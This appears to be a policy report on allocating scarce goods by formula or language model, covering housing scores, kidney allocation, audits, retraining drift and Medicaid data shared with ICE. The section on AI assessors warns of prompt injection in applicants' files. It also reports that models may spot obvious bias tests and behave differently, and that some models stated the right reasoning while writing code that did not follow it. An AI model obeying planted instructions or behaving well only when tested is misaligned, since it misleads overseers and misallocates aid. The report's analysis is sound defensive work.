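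The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged these rules. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled in their favour. It held that the government could not require people to apply online or count every payment into an applicant's account as income, and that applicants must be able to submit new evidence on appeal. The government sought leave to appeal. The ruling rests on South Africa's constitutional right to social assistance, so it doesn't bind other countries, but the point about evidence applies to any automated refusal. Australia's reviews handle evidence better than South Africa's did, because a reviewer can correct the answers. They still wouldn't help someone whose answers were accurate but whose problem the formula ignores.

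### Rules for the town

The town could allow overrides only on stated grounds, such as a fact that the score omits or has recorded wrongly, like a child's cancer treatment. "This family deserves it more" shouldn't qualify, because it replaces the town's definition of need with the caseworker's. A caseworker who thinks the formula gives too little weight to overcrowding should raise that with whoever sets the weights, since it affects every overcrowded household. The same approach would suit kidney allocation. A written rule could set how many refusals or hours must pass before an organisation may depart from the list, and how it must choose among the patients at the hospitals it then calls.

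A second official should approve each override before the town hands over the keys, since a flat can stand empty for two days without much harm. Where the good can't wait, as with donor hearts, an on-call reviewer fills the same role.

The town could hold back two of its 40 flats so that overrides don't displace households that have already received an offer. The ordinary cut-off would rise from 60 to 62. If caseworkers found two households with true needs of 75 whose scores were too low to qualify, the town would meet about 28 more points of need in total. If they found none, the two flats would go to the next households on the list a few weeks late.

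Each override should leave a record of the original score, the new fact, the evidence for it and the names of both officials. The town should log edits to a finished assessment in the same way, with the old answer next to the new one, or staff will edit assessments to avoid the override paperwork. These records also show where the formula needs repair. In June 2026, as Liao recounts, the Australian government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, a fast-moving, fatal illness, after the IAT had repeatedly missed the urgency of their cases. If assessors had been able to override the tool and give a reason, the department would probably have seen the pattern in its own files within weeks.

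The town should publish its override rates by group and count requests as well as approvals. The following hypothetical example covers several years and assumes equal need in both groups.

| | Applicants | Override requests | Approved | Approval rate | Overrides per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a caseworker | 500 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 5 |
| Applicants without one | 500 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 1 |

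An applicant with a caseworker is five times as likely to benefit from an override as one without, because caseworkers know how to ask for one. The approval rates suggest that officials treat everybody alike once a request is made. The town could narrow the gap by letting people request an override themselves, on the same form as an appeal.

Refusal letters should give the answers the town recorded, the score, the cut-off, and any single correction that would have changed the result. A family whose third child is missing from the file would then know what to send. The Ombudsman asked whether an outsider with the IAT's published rules and a person's answers could work out the same result, and that is a good standard for the formula itself.

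Appeals will still miss people who don't complain, who may be the worst off, so the town should also have an independent assessor recheck a random sample of refusals. A national programme such as Australia's could estimate an error rate of 5% to within about two percentage points with only 400 random reassessments. The Ombudsman's investigation did not produce an error rate. Reassessments take assessors' time, and Australia has little to spare. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. But 400 reassessments would add less than 0.5% to that queue.

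## Using a language model as the assessor

A general language model can process a whole case file, including caseworkers' notes, doctors' letters and the applicant's own account. The tools described so far first convert information about a person into a row of numbers, which leaves out any fact that has no column. The shortage of assessors makes it tempting to have a language model read the files instead.

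The town could give such a model its objective in words by pasting in the paragraph about months of stable housing, adding a household's file, and asking for a score from 0 to 100. Nobody would set the points for a child or a night in a car. The model would still weight these facts in effect, because changing them changes its score, but the weights are not written down, so the town could find them only by experiment. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) ran such an experiment for a freelance marketplace, asking a model to score invented profiles and then to rank them in groups of three. Australia's Ombudsman judged the aged-care formula by whether people could recompute their own scores from published rules, and a family refused by the town could not do that.

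### Homeless households in St. Louis

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested models on homelessness services in St. Louis. In one experiment, eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided which of two households should get scarce long-term housing with support and which should get emergency shelter. The instructions mentioned need but did not specify whether to favour the household in more trouble or the one more likely to do well.

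Given only forecasts of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, GPT-3.5 chose the higher-risk household 94% of the time, while the other seven models tended to choose the lower-risk one. An agency that switched models could therefore change its definition of need without editing its instructions. Given household details without forecasts, each model usually gave the same answer whenever a pair was repeated, but chose the household in greater need in some pairs and the one with better prospects in others. Lay people had responded in much the same way in an earlier experiment with the same ten pairs.

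The second experiment used real questionnaires from 2021 to 2024. These were confidential, so the team ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on its own computers. Each model compared about 40% of all possible pairs of households, and an algorithm combined the results into a ranking. The team did this twice for each model.

| Group | Households | Correlation between two Llama rankings | Correlation between two DeepSeek rankings | AUC of VI-SPDAT | Best AUC of any model ranking |
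|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The AUC here measures how well a ranking predicts which households caseworkers placed in intensive housing programmes, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

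A correlation of 0.25 is very low for this purpose. If the town ranked its hundred households twice and the two rankings correlated at this level, the two lists of forty winners would have about 20 households in common, compared with 16 on average for two plain lotteries.

The model rankings also correlated only weakly with scores from the VI-SPDAT interview (−0.20 to 0.22). This is weaker evidence against the models, because the interview's scores are unstable. The comparison with caseworkers' decisions also favours the interview, since caseworkers were supposed to use its score. But a ranking that changes this much between runs can't measure need well, however need is defined.

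The team also estimated which answers moved households up or down. In one Llama ranking of families, "couch-hopping" had a weight of 0.57 and "couch-surfing" −0.02, although they mean the same thing. A few unusual households could produce such a gap, but a fixed questionnaire with one box for both phrases would avoid the problem. Blank answers were also among the strongest influences.

These models were small even for 2025, so the rankings are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. They are more relevant to agencies that choose a small model because they have to keep files on their own machines.

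### Contradictions within a ranking

The same team's follow-up, by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, adds a check that doesn't require a second run. If a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, no ranking can agree with all three judgements. The check counts these circular trios, T, and compares them with the largest possible number:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

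A score of 1 means no contradictions. With 30 households, a model makes 435 pairwise comparisons. The households form 4,060 trios, of which at most 1,120 can be circular. A model with 112 circular trios would score 0.9, while deciding every comparison by coin toss would produce about 1,015 circular trios and a score of 0.09.

The team tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 on the St. Louis questionnaires and on emergency-room records. Llama had the fewest contradictions within a run on all four sets of data. Qwen's rankings were always the most repeatable, though it usually had the most contradictions. More comparisons made the rankings more repeatable, but the share of circular trios stayed about the same. An agency therefore needs to check both repeatability and contradictions, though neither check can detect a model that is wrong in the same way every time.

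### Choosing between kidney patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on invented choices between two patients. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people. When they differed only in how many family members depended on them, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer dependants, unlike most people.

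The larger differences appeared when one consideration had to outweigh another. People generally favoured younger patients but would sometimes choose an older one if the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. A points formula with one very large weight would make the same choices, but anyone reading it could see the weight.

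The models' answers also underrepresented disagreement among people. People chose against the majority in 17% of answers, while the rate for the models ranged from 0.2% to 6%. The models rarely chose the option to flip a coin, even in cases that divided people.

Training on 3,960 examples of human choices raised Qwen-3-14B's accuracy in predicting people's decisions from 58% to 77%. A simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78%, and an agency could print the tree on a page. So a language model has no obvious advantage when a case depends on only three facts.

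*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested newer models and found a very different result. It covered 12 models in 19 configurations, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Pro and Llama 4 Scout. The task was to decide which of two patients should get a kidney when one had harmed their own health, for example by drinking or smoking, and the other had not. The models held the first patient responsible for the behaviour about as much as people did (4.43 against 4.42 on a five-point scale). But 68% of people gave the kidney to the other patient, while configurations that reasoned at length before answering did so 9% of the time and the other configurations did so 25% of the time. Most configurations chose at random and rated a decision based on past behaviour as unfair.

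The 2025 models hardly ever randomised. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast to the scenario, in which the two patients were otherwise identical and the behaviour made no medical difference, rather than to newer models being more willing to randomise. They confirmed that rewording the random option as a coin flip did not change the result.

The majority isn't necessarily right here. The town's objective requires the software to ignore opinions about who deserves help, and randomising would meet that requirement. If the people running a programme wanted past behaviour to count, they would have to state that and check that the model complied.

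### Requests for money

Models did take blame into account when Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, gave 14 of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. The appeals had the same opening and closing but gave different causes for the need. When the models divided $10,000 among several applicants, people whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, got $469 more on average than people whose trouble came from their own choice, such as quitting a job. Those people in turn got $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause, such as drinking. People in this last group got $795 more if they said they had started treatment.

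Neither study explains why models ignored blame when allocating kidneys but not when allocating money. One possibility is that the cause of a money problem also helps predict whether help will last. A model may endorse a principle in one kind of task and not apply it in another.

Racial bias also depends on whether the model rates or ranks applicants. When models rated one appeal at a time, they slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, whose race they could infer only from names. When they ranked appeals side by side, they put Asian applicants slightly behind White ones. An agency that tested its model by rating applicants and then used it to rank them could get the direction of the bias wrong.

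Obvious tests also hid bias. When the appeals in a group differed only in names that signalled race, the typical model always split the money equally. The average gap between White applicants and another racial group rose from $36 to $121 when the appeals also described different situations, as real ones do. Lukk suggests that models may recognise the obvious version as a test, or may have seen similar examples in training. Equal shares are the right answer when only a name differs, but an unbiased model's gap should not grow when the comparison is harder to spot.

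### Applications written with AI

Applicants can use language models too, which makes a detailed, well-organised letter even weaker evidence of need. It was always poor evidence, because it also reflected education, fluency and free time. An official might still have treated it as a sign that the applicant badly needed help, because it took hours to write, but software can now write one in a minute.

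AI writing assistants can help people who write badly. Suppose half of the town's hundred households write well enough to score ten points above their true need, and writing ability is unrelated to need. With 40 flats to allocate, a good writer has a 45% chance of getting one and a poor writer has a 35% chance. If everyone uses an assistant and gains the same ten points, the ranking depends only on need, and both groups have a 40% chance. But if ten households have no access to an assistant, or don't trust one, their chance falls to 31%, while everyone else's is 41%. Those ten households may well be among the worst off.

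The example assumes that the assistant only improves the writing, but an assistant may also know which facts earn sympathy. In Lukk's study, one added statement about treatment was worth hundreds of dollars, and an assistant can suggest such a statement whether or not it is true. This makes both gaming and lying easier, so the town must make its allocation less responsive to the score, as the earlier calculations showed.

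An AI assessor may make matters worse. Pokharel and colleagues list known weaknesses of models used as judges, including a preference for longer answers and for text that the same model wrote. An applicant could therefore gain by writing with the same AI product the council uses. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that evaluators built on models such as Llama and Qwen tended to score text in Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic higher than text in English or French. These evaluators judged the quality of writing, not need, so the effect on a housing application is unknown. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested a closer case, in which 20 models allocated work among members of a simulated community. Many favoured efficiency over fairness, and persuasion easily changed their allocations.

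Submitted documents can also contain text aimed at the model, such as an instruction to raise the score. The town should treat everything in a file as evidence, never as an instruction, and a person should look at any file that appears to contain instructions to the model.

A safer design would use the model to copy facts from the file into a fixed form, with a page reference for each. The applicant could correct the form, staff could check it against records, and a published formula could calculate the score. Good writing alone would then not raise an applicant's score. The applicant's check matters because models miss things. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study at a Canadian child-welfare agency, found that models could follow themes through case notes but could not reliably identify which notes concerned the family's goals, especially in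 complex cases.

### Does the model pursue the objective it was given?

Sometimes a model pursues the wrong objective because nobody stated the right one. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models to write code for risk scores. The correct target was what would happen to people if the agency did not intervene. Old records mix people the agency helped with people it did not, which is the selective labels problem again.

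Without guidance, none of the six older models' child-welfare answers predicted the right target, while 23% of the answers from five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, did. When the instructions described the intervention and how the agency would use the score, nearly all of the newer models' answers were correct. When the instructions spelled out the target, assumptions and method, 99% to 100% of answers were correct across all the models.

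In 57% of their child-welfare answers without guidance, the newer models wrote that past decisions had affected the outcomes but produced code that did not adequately account for this. Human review may not catch such errors. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preference in 86% of choices about method.

An agency also needs to know whether a model will apply a rule it rates as unfair. Most of the models that Hosseini and colleagues tested rated it unfair to allocate a kidney based on past behaviour, and chose at random instead. Nobody had told them to count past behaviour, so this doesn't show that they would ignore such an instruction. An agency with a morally contentious rule, such as giving lower priority to people evicted for damaging a home, can test this by having the model score the same files with and without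 the rule and checking whether the scores change as the rule requires.

Training can improve behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that resembled the test also raised test scores, but did not improve results in separate audits.

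Kutasov and colleagues did not test the allocation of goods, but their last result suggests that an agency should keep some test cases secret from its supplier. A model trained on the published cases might pass them without applying the objective properly to others.

### A test before launch

The town can test a model with pairs of files that differ in one fact. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) does this with emergency patients, changing the patient's gender and keeping the clinical details the same. The town should also test facts that ought to change the score, because a model that gave everybody 50 would pass a test that used only irrelevant facts.

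| Change to the file | Correct effect under the town's objective |
|---|---|
| Add a child to a childless household | Score rises |
| Move an eviction from six weeks away to four months away | Household no longer qualifies |
| Change the applicant's nationality | None |
| Replace "sleeping on friends' sofas" with "couch-surfing" | None |
| Have an AI assistant rewrite the letter without changing the facts | None |

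1. Make 200 pairs from old files, with names and other identifying details replaced. Score each version in a new conversation, mixed in with unrelated files so that the comparison is not obvious. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), on medical allocation, reports that a model can respond differently to the same facts within a conversation and in a separate request. If the town will rank households side by side, it should test them side by side too.

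2. Score every version at least five times. If repeated scores for the same file have a standard deviation of 4 points, a 3-point difference in one pair means little. Across 200 pairs with one reading each, the standard error of the average difference is 4 × √2 / √200, or 0.4 points, so a consistent bias of 1 or 2 points would show up. Five readings reduce the error further and show which individual households have unstable scores.

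3. Change the order of the documents in each file and of the households in each comparison. The scores should stay within the range found in step 2. If they don't, the town should average over several orders or stop using the model for ranking.

4. Before looking at any results, write a rule for each factor that may not count. For nationality, the rule might be that changing it must not move the average score by more than 1 point in either direction, or take more than 2% of households across the cut-off beyond the share that cross on a repeat reading. The rule should also name the official who must suspend the model if it fails. Deleting the word "Nigerian" from the file is not enough, because *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites evidence that other details in clinical notes can trigger bias after explicit identifiers are gone. The town therefore needs further pairs that change an applicant's name,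 first language or place of worship, with the same limits for each.

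## Keeping the objective fixed after launch

The town's system could pass every test before launch and still be pursuing a different objective three years later. This value drift can happen when different people start to apply, when the system's decisions change the data that developers use to retrain it, when managers judge staff by another measure, or when somebody finds a new use for the programme or its data.

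### When the applicants change

Suppose the town's formula is accurate for most households but scores families who live with relatives 15 points too low. When those families make up a tenth of applicants, the average error is 1.5 points. If rents then rise and they come to make up four-tenths of applicants, the average error grows to 6 points, although nobody has changed the formula.

The town can catch this by comparing each year's applicants with the people in the data behind the formula. That data can become outdated. Before its 2026 update, Allegheny County's housing score relied on records that ended in September 2019 and so included nothing from the pandemic.

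### When the system changes its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. A housing score is performative because the people it ranks highly get flats. Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model, and each new model changes the data again. If this process settles, the model is "performatively stable", meaning its predictions match the outcomes that follow from using it. This should give an agency little reassurance, because a score that keeps a group out of housing may correctly predict that the group won't be housed.

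In an invented example, half of the town's hundred applicants use shelters and half sleep on friends' sofas. In both groups, need is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The first score puts sofa-surfers 8 points too low because they leave fewer records. Each January a supplier retrains the score to favour households that resemble past recipients. In effect, the new score puts sofa-surfers 4 points too low for every extra flat that shelter users received the year before.

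| Year | Points by which sofa-surfers score too low | Flats for shelter users | Flats for sofa-surfers | Average need of those housed | Refused households with needs above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 22 | 18 | 79.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 24 | 16 | 79.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 32 | 28 | 12 | 76.8 | 8 |
| 4 | 64 | 36 | 4 | 67.2 | 16 |
| 5 | 128 | 40 | 0 | 60.0 | 20 |

The average need of those housed barely changes in the first two years, so the town has little reason to worry. After the fifth year, the latest list of recipients contains no sofa-surfers, so a supplier who tests the score on that list can't find the error.

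The gap doubles each year because every point gives shelter users a further lead of half a flat, and every flat of that lead adds 4 points. If each flat added only 1 point, the gap would halve each year.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a general version of this condition. Suppose the average recorded outcome is s + βf, where f is the current prediction, s is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and β is the strength of the feedback. If developers retrain with a penalty δ on large predictions, the next model is

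f_next = (s + βf) / (1 + δ)

Repeated retraining settles when β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, with the prediction at s / (1 + δ − β). A large enough penalty can therefore make retraining settle even when feedback is strong. In the town β is 2, so a penalty of 3 would make the gap halve each year instead of doubling.

A model whose scores settle can still rank people wrongly if the feedback is stronger for some of them. Suppose s is 30 for two households, but β is 0.5 for one and 0.2 for the other, perhaps because caseworkers visit high scorers in shelters more often and so record more of their problems. Without a penalty, the two scores settle at 60 and 37.5, although the households are equally needy. Hardt's results also assume that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, however rarely, which isn't true in the town, where sofa-surfers stop appearing.

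Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from three consecutive versions of a model, by dividing the second change by the first. In the town, the difference between the two groups' average scores goes from 8 to 16 to 32. The changes are 8 and 16, which gives a ratio of 2, so the gap is doubling. If the town has kept the old versions, it could work this out in the third year, while sofa-surfers still get 12 flats. The method fails if the applicants or the strength of the feedback changed in the meantime.

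### How ratings affect transplant centres

Staff are often judged by a measure that has little to do with the allocator's objective, such as the savings target for British benefit reviews. US transplant centres are judged this way too. National policy sets the order in which patients are offered organs, but each centre decides which patients to list and which organs to accept.

Twice a year, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) rates every transplant centre in five tiers, based on survival on the waiting list, how quickly patients get transplants, and one-year graft survival (the share of transplanted organs that still work after a year). Anagnostides and colleagues point out that a centre with a poor rating can lose its insurance contracts or even its certification.

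Suppose a centre does 50 transplants a year, and 46 of the organs (92%) still work a year later. It then accepts five riskier organs, and four of them work. Four more people have a working organ, but the centre's survival rate falls to 90.9%. SRTR adjusts for risk, which removes the penalty if its model predicts one failure among the five. If the model treats these organs like any others, it predicts 4.4 failures in total. The centre has 5, about 14% more than predicted, so it looks worse than it should.

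Several studies suggest that centres have become too cautious. *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes* reports that the highest-priority patient's centre has become less likely to accept a kidney, and that more kidneys go to waste. It suggests a link with regulators' focus on short-term survival. *Heart Transplant Candidates Listed at Low First-Offer Organ Acceptance Rate Centers* (Choi, Mulvihill and colleagues, 2020) found that patients at centres that accept few first offers were more likely to die waiting for a heart.

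A heart centre's acceptance rate doesn't fully explain how many patients it loses on the waiting list. Small centres receive far fewer offers than large ones. Anagnostides and colleagues found that small centres generally lose more patients on the waiting list, even though they accept offers at a rate nearly 50% higher.

The timing of transplants offers a more direct test of whether ratings affect decisions. One of SRTR's reporting periods closes in April and another in October. In heart data from 2010 to 2024, acceptances and transplants rose in May, as they would if centres had put off risky operations until the new period began. The rise was statistically significant but small, and Anagnostides and colleagues say it needs a proper causal analysis. A similar rise each November would make their explanation more convincing.

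Ratings may also affect which patients centres accept. A centre can protect its figures by never listing a very sick patient, and regulators don't see those decisions. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that a centre can also keep a death out of its figures by removing the patient from the list first. About 20% of heart candidates left the list for reasons other than a transplant or death. Centres described more than a third of these patients as too sick for a transplant and put nearly a third under "Other". Some patients do become too ill for surgery, so these figures can't show how many removals were influenced by ratings.

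Some evidence also favours the ratings. *Associations Among Different Domains of Quality Among US Liver Transplant Programs* reports that one-year survival after a liver transplant rose from about 82% in 1992, soon after public reporting began, to 92% in 2020. Medicine also improved over those 28 years, so the ratings may account for only part of the rise. By 2020, 95% of liver programmes were within 7% of the average, which makes it hard to tell good programmes from bad ones by this measure.

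Ratings plausibly make centres more cautious, but nobody has shown how many patients this harms. SRTR could reduce the risk by giving more weight to survival from the day of listing, which counts patients who die while their centre turns down organs. Continuous monitoring would remove the deadline, but neither change would help patients whom no centre will list.

### When benefits data reaches immigration enforcement

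People who apply for Medicaid in the US must give their address. KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, used to promise applicants that it would not use their immigration status for enforcement. In July 2025 CMS agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) access to enrollees' names, addresses, Social Security numbers and other details. ICE later withdrew its own 2013 promise not to use such data, according to WBHM's *Medicaid can share data with ICE*.

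A group of states sued on 1 July 2025. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Improper Sharing of Medicaid Data with ICE*, a federal court temporarily blocked the sharing of those states' data in August, but Judge Vince Chhabria allowed part of it in December. The Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants’ Medicaid data* quotes him as saying that sharing basic personal and contact details was "clearly authorized by law". In the 22 states that were suing by then, CMS may share only those details, and only for people in the country unlawfully. The wider agreement can go ahead in the other states.

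CMS may be unable to follow that order. In the version of the data available to researchers, KFF found no code for people without legal status. The nearest code, for people who can get only emergency care, also covers some lawful immigrants. A 2025 law was due to put more lawful immigrants in that category from October 2026, so the code would then cover a different group.

In January 2026 CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that ICE passed the file to Palantir, a company whose app shows agents the addresses of people they may deport. Chhabria paused the sharing in late May. In July the government admitted that CMS had sent the file again by mistake. ICE deleted the new copy, then found that half a dozen users still had the January one.

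Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* reports that on 3 September Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the data of people with valid visas. He told the two sides to negotiate an agreement on others who are in the country lawfully but temporarily. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that a New York judge refused that same month to stop the federal health department from sharing aid recipients' data with other agencies, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm.

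Food aid has had stronger legal protection. The Department of Agriculture demanded states' records on recipients, and a federal judge found that the demand appeared to break the law governing the programme. The Illinois Attorney General says the court pointed to the government's stated plans to use the records for purposes unrelated to overseeing benefits. But 28 states had already handed theirs over, Raymond reported for Reuters. *States, D.C. Can't Enjoin 4 USDA SNAP Data Suits Despite Issue Overlap* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a judge declined in August to stop the government from suing four other states for the data.

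### Did eligible people stay away?

California offered Medicaid to low-income adults regardless of immigration status in 2025. Ong, Luebeck and colleagues (2026), in *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California*, compared adults in this expanded group, who are mostly undocumented, with other adult enrollees. In the second half of the year, enrolment fell by 4.8% in the expanded group and 2.3% among the others. They divided the expanded group's loss of about 70,000 people into three parts:

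| Possible cause | People | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Same trend as other enrollees | 33,400 | 48% |
| Arrests by ICE (upper estimate) | 13,700 | 20% |
| Unexplained, possibly fear | 22,900 | 33% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two, so it could include other causes. Ong and colleagues mention rising wages and the governor's May 2025 proposal to close the programme to new undocumented adults. California's health department blames the fall mostly on the return of eligibility checks after the pandemic. Researchers quoted in KFF Health News' *Medi-Cal Immigrant Enrollment Is Dropping. Researchers Point to Trump’s Policies* reply that the checks had fully resumed by mid-2024, a year before the fall began.

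Surveys also suggest that fear keeps some immigrants from seeking help. In KFF surveys, 8% of immigrant adults in 2023 and 12% in 2025 said they had avoided applying for help with food, housing or health care because they didn't want to draw attention to someone's immigration status. Among those who were probably undocumented, the share rose from 27% to 46%. *The role of nonfinancial factors* cites an earlier study in which 9.6% of adults in immigrant families with children said that someone in the family had avoided public health insurance for fear of losing the chance to get a green card.

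The evidence that fear keeps eligible people away is therefore fairly good. But none of these studies separates the effect of data sharing from that of raids, arrests and proposed changes to immigration rules.

The same thing could happen in the town without showing up in its figures. If ten of its forty neediest households are afraid to apply, the flats they would have received go to households with needs between 50 and 60. The average need of those housed falls from 80 to about 74. The town has still housed the neediest forty applicants, so its records show no exclusion errors.

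A promise on a website is weak protection, since officials can withdraw it. A legal limit on how data can be used is stronger, as the food-aid cases suggest, and not collecting the data is safer still. The town can judge need without knowing anyone's nationality, so it shouldn't ask unless the law requires it.

### When the money runs out

Suppose the town can afford only 30 flats next year. It raises the cut-off from 60 to 70, and ten households that would have qualified this year get nothing. Raising the cut-off is legitimate rationing if the town announces it. The town should write to a household at 64 to explain that its need is still high but there are too few flats.

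It becomes drift if the letter says that a new assessment found the household's need to be low. The family would then waste an appeal on its medical evidence when its complaint is about the budget. The council could report that it had met all high need. The false finding would also stay in the files, and a model retrained on them would learn to rate similar households as low need.

The town can avoid this by keeping two thresholds. The first defines high need, and it stays at 60 unless someone has a reason unrelated to money to change it. The second is the minimum score for getting a flat this year. The households that fall between the two are the town's unmet need, and the town should publish how many there are.

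The same rule should apply to less visible cuts. Removing the points for overcrowding, for example, could shorten the list as much as raising the cut-off. If the town makes such a change because of money, it should say so.

### Controlling changes

The town should start by publishing a numbered, dated version of its objective, so that people can compare the running system with it. Each version should state the outcome, weights and exclusions, as well as who may use the data and how managers judge the staff. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* summarises the argument, from a study of Peru's household-targeting system, that such software can change how a government decides who deserves support.

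The town then needs rules about who can approve a change:

| Change | Who approves it | What the town publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of a software fault | Head of housing | Decisions that the fault affected |
| Retraining on newer records | Independent reviewer | Flats for each group under the old and new versions |
| New target, weights or threshold | Elected council | Who among last year's applicants would gain or lose |
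| New performance measure for staff | Elected council | How staff could meet it without serving people in need |
| New use of the data | Elected council, within the law | The new use, before anyone shares the data |

Retraining should have its own limit because it can change the objective while looking like maintenance. The town could require a council vote whenever a new version would change a group's share of the flats by more than three percentage points. In the retraining example, sofa-surfers' share falls from 45% to 40% in the second year, so the second version would have needed a vote.

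### A lottery as a comparison group

To know whether its objective still makes sense, the town has to know how getting a flat affects people. It can learn this from its lottery for close calls. If it allocates the last ten flats by lottery among households with need scores between 50 and 70, it can compare the winners and losers two years later.

Ten winners and ten losers are too few for one year's results to be reliable. If the number of months housed has a standard deviation of 8 across households, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of 3.6 months. Pooling five years of lotteries reduces the standard error to 1.6 months, which is small enough to detect a benefit of six months.

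The ethical objection is that a household may lose a flat to a less needy one partly so that the town can learn something. The town can reply that it gives out just as many flats, that its scores can't reliably separate households this close together, and that it may already be housing the wrong people every year without knowing it. This reply works only if the scores are that imprecise, so it would not justify drawing lots between a heart patient who may die this week and one who can safely wait. The town should tell applicants about the comparison, have an outside ethics committee approve it, and stop once the answer is clear.

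A lottery also can't help people whose scores are far below the cut-off. In the fifth year of the retraining example, the cut-off is 20 and a sofa-surfer with a need of 100 scores −28. The lottery has to begin while the excluded group's scores are still close enough to the cut-off for them to take part.

### Rechecking refusals and setting an end date

The town's random rechecks of refusals can find people whom the lottery misses. Suppose an assessor who can't see the scores revisits 15 of the 60 refused households each year. In the retraining example, the assessor would find, on average, 0.5 households with a need above 60 in the first year, 2 in the third and 4 in the fourth. All of them would be sofa-surfers, so the town should report the results by group.

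These checks still miss people who never applied. The town could ask clinics, schools and food banks to help survey people in poor housing, without giving their names to the housing office.

Finally, the system should have an end date, perhaps three years after launch. To renew it, the council would have to read the results and vote, so those who want to keep the system would have to make the case for it. The town also needs a simple, published points formula to use if the vote fails or comes late, or families will have to wait while the council debates. The town should also set a date for deleting its data, because deleting a file is much harder once other people have it, as ICE's stray copies show.

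### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The company or agency that develops it must manage its risks throughout its life, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation, build in logs and human oversight, and monitor its performance in use. If the system keeps learning after launch, the developer must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

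The authority that uses the system must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use, assign competent staff to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that the system plays a part in decisions about them. People can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

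These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act won't require a randomised comparison group, a published estimate of exclusion errors or an end date. Data-protection law will still mostly govern whether an agency may pass applicants' records to the police or immigration officials.
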